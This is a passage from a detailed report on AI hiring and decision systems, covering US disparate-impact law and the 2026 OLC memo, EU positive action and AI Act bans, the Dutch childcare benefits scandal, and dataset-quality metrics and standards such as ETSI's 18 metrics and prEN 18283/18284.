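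A separate order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 23 July 2025), covers the large language models that federal agencies buy. In it, without naming Gemini, Trump cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The models agencies buy must be truthful and give weight to historical accuracy, and their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A vendor that breaks the terms may have to pay for its model's removal. The order sets no requirements for training data and does not apply to models sold only to private customers.

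The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on AI in July 2026. Under the proposal, an AI company might be deceiving consumers if it steered answers towards ideological aims it had not disclosed (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's AI law as an example of state pressure on companies to alter their models' output. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the original version of that law did not expressly require ideological bias.

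The Justice Department had also moved to join a lawsuit against the Colorado law by Elon Musk's company xAI on 24 April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department argued that the state violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

### The June 2026 memo

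The government's fullest legal argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's memo of 9 June 2026 to the EEOC. Its lawyers did not conclude that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are void. They concluded that the provisions are constitutional only as a means of uncovering likely intentional discrimination, and they would change each stage of a claim:

- An employer would have to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job-related unless the claimant showed otherwise.
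- The claimant would have to prove that the particular practice, and not some outside cause, produced the gap.
- Any alternative she proposed would have to work equally well for the employer, including on cost.

These changes would probably defeat the claim against the hiring firm. Copying its managers' past decisions is arguably a reasonable way to screen applicants. To train the better model on who was suited to the job, assessors would have to review the rejected files, and the firm could object to the expense.

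Two parts of the memo's reasoning are open to challenge. In *Griggs*, the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held the employer liable anyway. The memo responds that those findings were controversial and that the risk of hidden intent was serious. Congress also stated in 1991 that it was codifying "business necessity" as the Court understood it in *Griggs* and other cases before 1989, which makes it harder to argue that "necessary" means merely useful.

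The EEOC has acted on much of the memo. At the end of June 2026 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by citing good-faith reliance on them. In October the commission withdrew its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has also sent its proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review.

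| Area | What the executive changed | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Federal agencies dropped disparate-impact enforcement and withdrew guidance | Title VII, which only Congress can amend and only courts can authoritatively interpret or strike down |
| Programmes with Justice Department funding | The department repealed its rules on unintended effects | Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination |
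| Credit | The consumer bureau removed the effects test | The credit statute, which courts may still read more broadly |
| Language models for federal agencies | Contracts must require truthfulness and neutrality | State discrimination law |

*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) emphasises that private claims therefore continue. A company that stops checking its tools because federal agencies have lost interest can still lose a lawsuit brought by an applicant. The lawyers who wrote the memo also set aside age discrimination, because the Constitution protects against it less strictly, so their reasoning does not directly apply to the collective action over age in *Mobley*. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the memo a risk to employers.

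### The states' reply

The fourteen State Attorneys General issued their guidance on 17 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). They argue that disparate-impact liability is constitutional, that such protections date back to the New Deal of the 1930s, and that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute. They will keep enforcing their own states' laws, and they recommend that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair.

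Both sides accept that statistics can "smoke out" hidden intent. The Office of Legal Counsel would confine disparate-impact liability to that purpose. The attorneys general would also use it against unconscious prejudice and against neutral rules that exclude people for no good reason, even when nobody meant harm. The narrower version could miss a model that reproduces the prejudices of earlier decision-makers because it was trained on their labels, since its builders may not have intended to discriminate.

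The attorneys general are right about the limits of executive power but less convincing when they say that civil rights laws do not set people against each other. Removing an irrelevant requirement can widen the pool of good applicants, but New Haven had only eight lieutenant's jobs to fill, and any change in who got them would have disappointed someone.

### Is it unlawful to rebalance training data?

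If a developer changes the training data according to race or sex so that the model treats groups more evenly, this might count as disparate treatment of the people it disadvantages. No US court appears to have ruled on the question, and the answer probably depends on how the developer uses the information about race or sex.

Correcting for group differences most clearly conflicts with the law when it uses a person's sex to decide about them. If an employer added ten points to every woman's score, it would conflict with a 1991 provision of Title VII that forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to set different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision has no exception for a test that underrates one group.

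Using sex to check a model is much safer than using it to adjust scores, because comparing error rates for men and women changes nobody's score. Even so, the Office of Legal Counsel's lawyers complain that the EEOC's rules lead employers to examine almost everything by race. Bloomberg Government reports that the memo has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

Repairing a model is harder to classify. The firm could have assessors review every file by the same standard and correct every wrong label, including those of the five suitable men its managers rejected. That would treat all applicants alike. Or it could give the records of successful women extra weight in training until the model selects men and women at the same rate. The finished model would still apply one formula to everyone without using anyone's sex as an input, but the developer would have chosen the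 formula for its effect on women, and some men would lose interviews as a result.

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in 2020 that courts were likely to regard many such techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", with serious legal risks. The memo's reasoning supports that warning, since its lawyers count even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Zachary Lipton and colleagues made a different objection in 2018, that a model required to even out results between men and women without using sex as an input may instead favour traits that correlate with sex. In their simulated hiring data, such a model favoured applicants with long hair, which helped some men and hurt women with short hair.

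Other scholars think the law leaves more room for correction. Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that using race to decide which information a model should consider need not be disparate treatment of the people it scores. Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that removing unfairness from a model often involves no preference, because nobody is entitled to an advantage that comes from a flawed model. Jason Bent defended some race-aware design in 2020 as lawful affirmative action. He relies on Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 that allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans. Those decisions still stand, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes, but the memo's lawyers question them.

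Both sides can cite *Ricci*. The majority condemned a change made for racial reasons after the candidates had taken the test, but it also wrote that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. Richard Primus suggested in 2010 that the visibility of the victims mattered, since particular firefighters had studied, passed and then lost their chance at promotion. On that reading, a developer who repairs a model before it scores anyone is in a stronger position than a firm that retrains its model because it dislikes the composition of this year's shortlist. Evidence that particular labels were wrong would also help, because the developer could then explain the repair as correcting errors rather than pursuing target rates.

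### Positive action in EU law

EU law permits positive action, meaning measures that give an underrepresented group specific advantages, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a German rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men where women held fewer than half the posts. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer had to consider each man's individual circumstances and could choose him if they outweighed the priority for women. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that put adequately qualified women ahead of better-qualified men.

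A model that gave every woman bonus points would be hard to defend under these limits, because it would apply the preference automatically and could rank a weaker candidate above a stronger one. The Court has been more lenient about opportunities before the final decision. In *Badeck* (2000) it allowed a German state to reserve training places for women and to guarantee interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. An employer might therefore find it easier to defend a tool that expands the interview list than one that chooses who is hired.

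Correcting a wrong label gives nobody an advantage, so it probably does not need to qualify as positive action. Weighting women's records until the selection rates match is more doubtful. Legislators did not specify whether the "appropriate measures" in Article 10 may include such weighting.

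## The case that better data is not enough

A system can treat every group alike and still harm people if the institution using it has a bad goal or responds too harshly to what the system finds. Critics who make this point think that people who argue about datasets and selection rates have already assumed that the institution should use the system. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is some of these critics' best evidence, although parts of it also support their opponents.

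### Fair tools in unfair systems

Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of the software inside them. They describe five mistakes, or "traps", that researchers in their own field, fair machine learning, make.

In the framing trap, designers check a model's output as if it were the final decision. American courts, for example, use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70 of 100 white defendants and 70 of 100 Black defendants. If judges follow every recommendation except 14 of those to release Black defendants, they release 70 white defendants and 56 Black defendants. The tool would pass a test of equal selection rates, and better training data would not close the gap.

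The ripple effect trap means forgetting that a new tool changes how people behave. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. Judges who use it for sentencing may give more weight to preventing further crimes, because the score is supposed to measure that risk, and less to rehabilitation, which it does not measure.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting with different concerns, even from one court to another. The formalism trap is to treat fairness as a formula, although it also depends on reasons and procedures. For example, whether an employer can legally fire a worker may depend on whether the reason is her race or her poor work, even though she loses her job either way. In the solutionism trap, designers start from the technology and never consider not building it. Selbst and colleagues recommend strongly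 resisting a new tool when the setting is too complex to model.

Balayn and Gürses (2021) make a similar criticism of EU policy in *Beyond Debiasing*. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, commissioned their work but did not adopt it as its own position. Balayn and Gürses argue that relying on debiasing, which means altering data or a model to reduce a measured bias, lets the companies that provide AI decide what counts as discrimination and how much correction is enough. The final text of Article 10, which legislators adopted three years later, still leaves providers much of this discretion.

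They also point out that fairness measures don't assess whether a system's goal is acceptable. A program that assigned bad working conditions equally to all groups of job seekers would count as unbiased. They cite a 2019 satire by Os Keyes and colleagues about improving the fairness of an imaginary algorithm for turning elderly people into food. Face recognition is a realistic example. Better accuracy on darker faces helps people unlock their phones, but it also helps a police force that wants to target a minority.

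Equal treatment at one stage can also hide exclusion at the next. A recruitment platform might send equal shares of blind and sighted applicants an online test that the blind applicants cannot complete.

Balayn and Gürses would still use debiasing for the narrow purposes it suits. They want every assessment of bias to also examine the system's objectives, and they want affected people to be able to trigger audits and contest a system. Their examples show how debiasing can fail but not how often it does.

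### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a childcare allowance. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks many claims only later, so a parent's mistake can grow into a large debt. From 2011 the authority focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home.

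*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is the most detailed official account of the authority's software. From 2013 the authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each application received a total between 0 and 1, and every month the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff.

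The staff could not see which indicators had produced a score. They could withhold the payment, and they usually asked the parents for evidence.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though not enough to make it high without other indicators. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, and the surviving documents confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The authority then removed it because it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications.

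The regulator judged the indicator discriminatory. Foreigners can claim the allowance if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The model therefore added risk points to people who were entitled to it.

Second nationalities were a separate problem. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the authority still recorded the second nationalities of more than 1.4 million people, and that this information affected their chances of getting an allowance. The regulator found that keeping the information was unlawful, but also that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other passport they held. The regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

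Officials also used nationality without the model. In January 2014, a team investigating organised fraud received a tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, which investigators had linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, the team extracted data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including 6,047 who had applied for the childcare allowance. In its own analysis, the team found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The next month, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, officials extracted data on all 363 Bulgarians who had recently applied for childcare allowance. They classified 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters.

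The tax authority says that it did not use the model to select cases of organised fraud, although investigators sometimes looked up people's scores.

Officials treated parents most harshly after deciding that the parents had done something wrong. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authority had applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. Parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to many parents they accused of intent or gross negligence.

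An estimated 26,000 parents had been affected when the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials have since recognised more than 30,000. Statistics Netherlands found that authorities placed 1,115 children of affected parents outside their homes between 2015 and 2020, but it did not establish that the debts were the cause. These totals cover everyone affected by the enforcement, including people the model did not select.

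The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. It held the names of 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* reports that many entries were wrong and that the authority had no legal basis for keeping the list.

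### What better data could have changed

Better data would have prevented some of this harm, but probably not the worst of it.

| What went wrong | Would better data have helped? |
|---|---|
| The model added risk points for being foreign | Yes. The authority could have removed nationality, or used lawful residence instead |
| The authority kept second nationalities it did not need | Yes. It could have deleted them |
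| The blacklist contained false suspicions | Partly. Corrections would have cleared some people, but the list would still have been unlawful |
| Staff did not know why the model had selected a family | No. They needed an explanation of the score |
| Investigators extracted data on everyone of one nationality | No. The nationality records could be accurate and the search still discriminatory |
| Parents had to repay a full year's allowance over a small gap | No. This came from the authority's reading of the law |

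In the case in the first row, nationality helped the model predict incorrect applications until 2018, according to the authority, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had a reason to keep it. A feedback loop may also have distorted the labels if officials had checked foreign applicants more closely in earlier years. The regulator's findings do not show whether this happened. The regulator objected regardless, because it considered distinguishing applicants by nationality disproportionate to the model's purpose.

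The repayment rule is the clearest example of the limits of better data. Suppose 50 Dutch and 50 foreign families each received €9,000 and could not document €300 of their costs. A perfect model would flag all 100 families and nobody else, so its error rates would be zero for both groups. The families would still owe €900,000, because the all-or-nothing rule requires them to repay the full amount. If the authority had reclaimed only the undocumented €300 from each family, the total debt would have been €30,000, about 97% less, without any improvement to the model.

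Defenders of data rules can fairly reply that the model helped determine which families faced this rule. If it selected foreign families for checks more often, they also ran a greater risk of ruinous debt. Removing the nationality indicator would have distributed that risk more fairly, but some families would still have had to repay everything.

### Uses the EU bans outright

EU legislators accepted part of the critics' argument in Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI regardless of data quality. The bans on social scoring and certain crime predictions have applied since February 2025. In the recitals, legislators give the danger of discrimination and exclusion as a reason for banning social scoring, and the presumption of innocence as a reason for restricting crime prediction.

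The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines social scoring as evaluating or classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. For example, a city could not use AI to move a family down the housing queue because of a score based on their overdue library books, even if every library record were correct.

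The ban on crime prediction covers systems that assess a person's risk of committing an offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. A model that predicted that a man would commit burglary based only on his age, income and family would therefore be illegal, even if such predictions were usually right. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

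Article 5 also bans systems that infer race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets. It forbids employers and schools from using AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Balayn and Gürses had questioned whether anyone could reliably infer a person's feelings from their face or heart rate. If the measurement is invalid, collecting it from a more representative group of people does not help.

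These bans are narrow. The word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction allows systems that combine profiling with other evidence. The ban also does not cover a program that predicts crime in a district, as PredPol did, because such a program does not assess a particular person. A new version of the Dutch model would probably fall outside this ban too, because an incorrect benefit claim is not necessarily a crime. The model might count as prohibited social scoring if it led to disproportionate treatment. Otherwise it would be allowed as a high-risk system, subject to Article 10 and the Act's other requirements.

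### Are human decisions any fairer?

Supporters of automation reply that critics should compare a model with the people it would replace. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that unaided judgements about defendants can be biased. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent American employers almost 5,000 fictitious CVs. Those with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. An employer that refuses to automate may continue this discrimination.

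The Dutch case gives this reply some support. Staff, not the model, decided to extract data on every Ghanaian applicant. The model also left better evidence than the staff's searches did. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could read eight scorecards and see when nationality disappeared from them. But an official had deleted the results of searches that counted applications by nationality, so the regulator could not establish how often staff had run these searches or what they had done with the results. The tax authority had also told the regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and its benefits director corrected that statement two years later.

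A model is easier to inspect only if its owner keeps proper records and lets outsiders see them. The tax authority had not documented the model's training before March 2016, and the parents could not examine the scorecards.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared human and algorithmic decisions. They studied about 750,000 New York City defendants and trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court if released. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on cases being assigned more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency. This let them take the defendants whom lenient judges had released and test whether the model was better than stricter judges at choosing which of them to jail.

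In the main simulation, the model could either cut missed court appearances by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed appearances. Without constraints, it would have made the jailed population slightly more Black than the judges did. When the researchers required equal release rates across racial groups, missed appearances still fell by about 23%.

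These gains depend on judges following the model's recommendations. In Kentucky, where judges had to consider risk scores starting in 2011, Megan Stevenson (2018) found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk score. Selbst and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure, which a designer who tested only the scores would have missed.

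The New York study measured who could better predict missed court appearances, not whether jail was a reasonable response to that risk. A similar study of the Dutch model could have compared how well software and staff found incorrect claims, but it would not have shown whether a family should lose a year's allowance for making one.

An institution that rejects a model can select cases at random instead of going back to having staff choose whom to suspect. Had the Dutch authority done this, every family would have had the same chance of a check, and the resulting labels would not have depended on earlier suspicions. Random checks would probably have found fewer mistakes for the same effort and troubled more parents who had made none. These drawbacks help explain why officials keep looking for a fairer model, as Amsterdam did for its own welfare checks.

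## Can dataset quality be measured and standardised?

Developers can quantify how representative, correct and complete a dataset is, which are three of the main criteria in Article 10. The arithmetic is simple, but the results depend on facts that the dataset does not contain, such as who will apply for a job next year or which rejected applicants would have done it well. Standards bodies are trying to turn these measurements into procedures for companies to follow. In Europe, this has involved them in a dispute over what fairness means and who may define it.

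### Formulas for three legal criteria

To measure representativeness, a developer can compare a group's share of the data with its share of the people on whom the system will be used:

Representation gap = group's share of the dataset − group's share of the target population

Suppose 6 of the hiring firm's 200 records (3%) come from disabled applicants, who will make up 10% of future applicants. The gap is −7 percentage points. This gap depends on the choice of target population. For an engineering job, women might be 20% of applicants but 48% of workers in the region. A dataset in which 30% of the records are women's would overrepresent them relative to applicants but underrepresent them relative to the region's workers.

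The gap also doesn't reflect absolute numbers. Six people are too few to test a model on, but 3% of a dataset of 200,000 would be 6,000 people, which is probably plenty. A developer therefore needs to report the number of people in each group as well as the gap.

Correctness, for labels, is a matter of how often they are wrong in each group:

Label error rate = wrong labels in the group / labels checked in the group

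If 23 of the 70 women the managers rejected were suited and 3 of the 30 they hired were not, 26 of the 100 labels for women are wrong. For men, 10 of the 100 labels are wrong, because the managers rejected 5 suited men and hired 5 unsuited ones. The error rate for the whole dataset is 18%, so reporting only that rate would conceal the difference between women and men. The direction of the errors also matters, since 23 of the 26 errors about women were wrongful rejections, compared with 5 of the 10 about men.

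To estimate these rates, the firm would need assessors to review the files. If they check only 50 of the women's files and find 13 errors, the estimate of 26% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

For completeness, the developer counts missing values in each group:

Missing rate = missing values in the group / values required for the group

Suppose the firm requires every record to include a rating of the person's performance after a year in the job. It can rate only the 50 men and 30 women it hired, not the 50 men and 70 women it rejected, so the missing rate is 50% for men and 70% for women. If it requires only the hiring decision, the dataset is complete. The formula also leaves out people who have no record, such as those who never saw the vacancy.

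Relevance, another criterion in Article 10, has no obvious formula because someone has to judge whether a feature is related to the job.

### ISO/IEC 5259-2 and ETSI's 18 metrics

The main international reference is ISO/IEC 5259-2, a 2024 standard on data quality for analytics and machine learning. According to BSI, the British standards body, it provides a data quality model, a set of measures and guidance on reporting for organisations of every type. It adds characteristics that matter for machine learning, such as balance, diversity and representativeness, to older lists that include accuracy and completeness. It gives developers a common vocabulary for comparing results, but they still have to decide which characteristics matter for their purpose and what score is good enough.

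ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, published its own formulas in May 2026. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics. In Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, they fall into four groups: basic soundness, usability, fairness and privacy. ETSI tried them out on simulated sensor readings from jet engines and on the Adult census data, which Ceccon and colleagues also used. Some of the census results were as follows:

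| Metric | What ETSI calculated | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of values present | 99.1% | Whether more values are missing for some groups |
| Coverage | Race categories that appear in the data | 5 of 5 | How many people are in each category |
| Label quality | People with capital gains above $50,000 whose label is "high earner" | 153 of 153 | The labels of the other 32,408 people |
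| Representation bias | Women's rate of high income divided by men's | 0.36 | Women's share of the records |

The last row shows the gender bias that ETSI found. In the data, 30.6% of men and 10.9% of women earned more than $50,000. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.36, far below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that ETSI borrows as a warning sign.

Despite its name, this metric does not measure representation. Women make up 33% of the records but were about 46% of American workers in 1994, when the Census Bureau collected the data. The ratio would be about the same if the dataset contained only 100 women, 11 of them high earners. A low ratio also does not show that the data are wrong, because American women did earn less than men in 1994 and even an accurate survey could fail the test. The ratio is more useful as a warning that a model trained on these data will probably predict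 high incomes for fewer women, which may or may not matter for its intended use.

The perfect score for label quality may also be misleading, because ETSI checked fewer than 0.5% of the labels and chose those that were easiest to verify. ETSI acknowledges that measuring the true accuracy of data about people often requires an outside source, such as tax records.

Improving one score can also make the data worse in another respect. ETSI's anonymity metric measures the size of the smallest group of people who share the same age, race, sex and country of origin, and a dataset gets the worst result if anyone is unique. A 90-year-old man from South Korea might be the only such person in the census data. Deleting his record would remove the risk of identifying him and leave coverage at 100%, since other people of Asian origin would remain. A developer who relied on these two scores could steadily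 remove people with the rarest combinations of traits.

ETSI's document is a technical report, so nobody has to follow it. It recommends turning the definitions into a formal specification and developing standard tests. According to Markovic, the group behind it has built an open-source tool that scores any dataset on all 18 metrics.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues designed their Data Bias Profile for developers who have no clean data to compare with their own. It combines three measures that a developer can calculate from the dataset itself.

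The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the Adult data, it is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 for sex. A value of zero means the groups are the same size, which isn't necessarily representative, so the researchers suggest basing acceptable limits on the target population. The second measure, which they also used in their experiments, is proxy strength.

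The third, the separation difference, is meant to detect label bias. The developer trains a model on the labels and checks how often it ranks a person with a favourable label above a person with an unfavourable one. In the hiring example, the formula would be:

Separation difference = ½ × [(A − B) + (C − D)]

| Symbol | How often the model ranks... | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| A | a hired man above a rejected woman | 0.95 |
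| B | a hired woman above a rejected man | 0.75 |
| C | a hired man above a rejected man | 0.85 |
| D | a hired woman above a rejected woman | 0.81 |

With these values, the separation difference is ½ × (0.20 + 0.04) = 0.12. A positive result means the model separates hired women from rejected applicants less well. One would expect this if the managers had turned down women whose CVs resembled those of people they hired.

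When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged their datasets, each measure responded to the fault it was designed to find. This is useful, but it does not solve the firm's main problem. The firm's 200 records would be the same whether the managers had missed 23 suitable women or only 3, and so would every number in the profile. A positive separation difference could also have an innocent cause, such as CVs that contain less useful information about women.

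The profile may be better at showing where to look first. For race in the Folktables employment data, the representation difference is 0.78, more than twice the figure for sex in the Adult data. A developer who considered only group sizes would worry more about Folktables, even though its proxies are much weaker and wrong labels are therefore less likely to widen the gap between its groups. The researchers call the profile a proof of concept.

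### What documentation can and cannot show

Some important facts about a dataset cannot be expressed as a score. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its questions cover the dataset's purpose and contents, how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses are suitable and who maintains the dataset.

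In its datasheet, the hiring firm would explain that the labels are managers' decisions and that it does not know how the rejected applicants would have performed. A vendor who bought the records would know not to treat "rejected" as "unsuited". However, people can only write down what they know and are willing to admit. Managers who are unaware of their own prejudice will not mention it, so a thorough datasheet can accompany a dataset full of wrong labels.

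Outsiders also have trouble checking what a developer writes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare several levels of disclosure, from a description of the data to full access:

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|
| Sources, size and cleaning of the data | Very little from the finished model, which may have learned from a text without ever reproducing it |
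| Consent, licences and the pay of people who labelled the data | Almost nothing from the model, so the first sign of a false statement may be a complaint from a worker or supplier |
| Whether a particular document is in the data | Whether that document is included, although near-copies can blur the answer |
| A sample of the data | Whether the developer used the sample, but not what else it used |
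| All the data | The contents, but not easily whether the developer held something back |

Shen and colleagues argue that transparency laws often require too little to achieve their aims. California's AB 2013, for instance, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. A reader could learn from such a summary that a developer used web pages, but could not calculate a representation gap or a label error rate. The researchers also warn that governments may not check whether disclosures are accurate, and that even accurate ones may not change what developers do.

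The EU's rules for high-risk systems are stronger in one respect, because authorities can demand the full datasets. The authorities would still have to pay someone to review the labels, and the public cannot see the data.

### Why a standard must choose between fairness measures

A developer with perfect data would still have to decide what a model should equalise. In the earlier case where the managers missed only 3 suited women, 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are suited to the job. If a model recommends 40 of the suited men and 24 of the suited women, its false negative rate is 0.2 for both sexes. If it also recommends 10 unsuited men and 6 unsuited women, its precision, the share of recommended people who are suited, is 0.8 for both sexes.

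The model satisfies two common definitions of fairness and fails two others:

| Definition | What must be equal | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of suited people whom the model recommends | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive parity | Share of recommended people who are suited | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unsuited people whom the model recommends | 20% | 8.6% |
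| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model recommends | 50% | 30% |

The difference in the third row is not a flaw that a better programmer could remove. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that these quantities are tied together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the precision and FNR is the false negative rate. In the formula, p × (1 − FNR) is the share of the whole group that is both suited and recommended. Multiplying it by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share that is unsuited but recommended. At a precision of 0.8, for example, the model recommends one unsuited person for every four suited people, so this factor is 0.25. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group that is unsuited, then gives the false positive rate.

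The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for men and (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086, for women. If precision and the false negative rate are the same for both sexes, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the model never recommends an unsuited person.

The developer could make the false positive rates match by recommending 14 unsuited women instead of 6. Precision for women would then fall to 24 out of 38, or 63%, so the employer would have reason to trust the model's recommendations of women less.

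Chouldechova was writing about Compas, a risk score for American defendants. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that the program rated about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind Compas replied that a given rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and the program could not have satisfied both because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants.

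The same conflict can arise before anyone trains a model. If the managers missed only 3 suited women and the firm corrects every label, its data will show 50 suited men and 30 suited women. The label error rate is zero for both sexes, but ETSI's ratio is 0.6, so the dataset fails that test for bias. With these 200 applicants, the firm could not honestly meet a standard that required both correct labels and a ratio of at least 0.8.

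### The European drafts on data and bias

In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Following these standards will be voluntary. But once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers.

Work on the European standards supporting the AI Act is late. The Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at a meeting in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The first standard, on quality management, reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026). Two others that matter for Article 10 are still drafts, as the "pr" in their names indicates.

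The first of these, prEN 18284, defines metrics and a method for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of datasets, according to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. It applies to training, validation and test data for any AI technology. The StandICT.eu entry gives no date for public comment or adoption. James Davenport, who leads the working group, outlined a June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). That version had separate chapters on raw data and labels, and others on the release and maintenance of datasets and the independence of test data.

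The other draft, prEN 18283, is about bias, and it has an eventful timetable:

| Date | Stage of prEN 18283 |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Project begins |
| June 2025 | Davenport asks for outside help with the section on measures of bias |
| March 2026 | Working draft goes out for a five-week consultation |
| October 2026 | Public comment opens |
| November 2026 | Date on the German edition of the draft |

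The first and last dates come from *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project page of DIN, the German standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the March consultation, in which Europe's trade union confederation proposed more guidance on reducing bias. Napolitano reports the October opening.

Under the October draft, as she describes it, a provider must first identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it must choose a metric, justify the choice and set a limit on acceptable error before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile", which is part of the technical documentation and is unrelated to Ceccon and colleagues' similarly named profile. The draft states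 that a system cannot do best on every metric at once.

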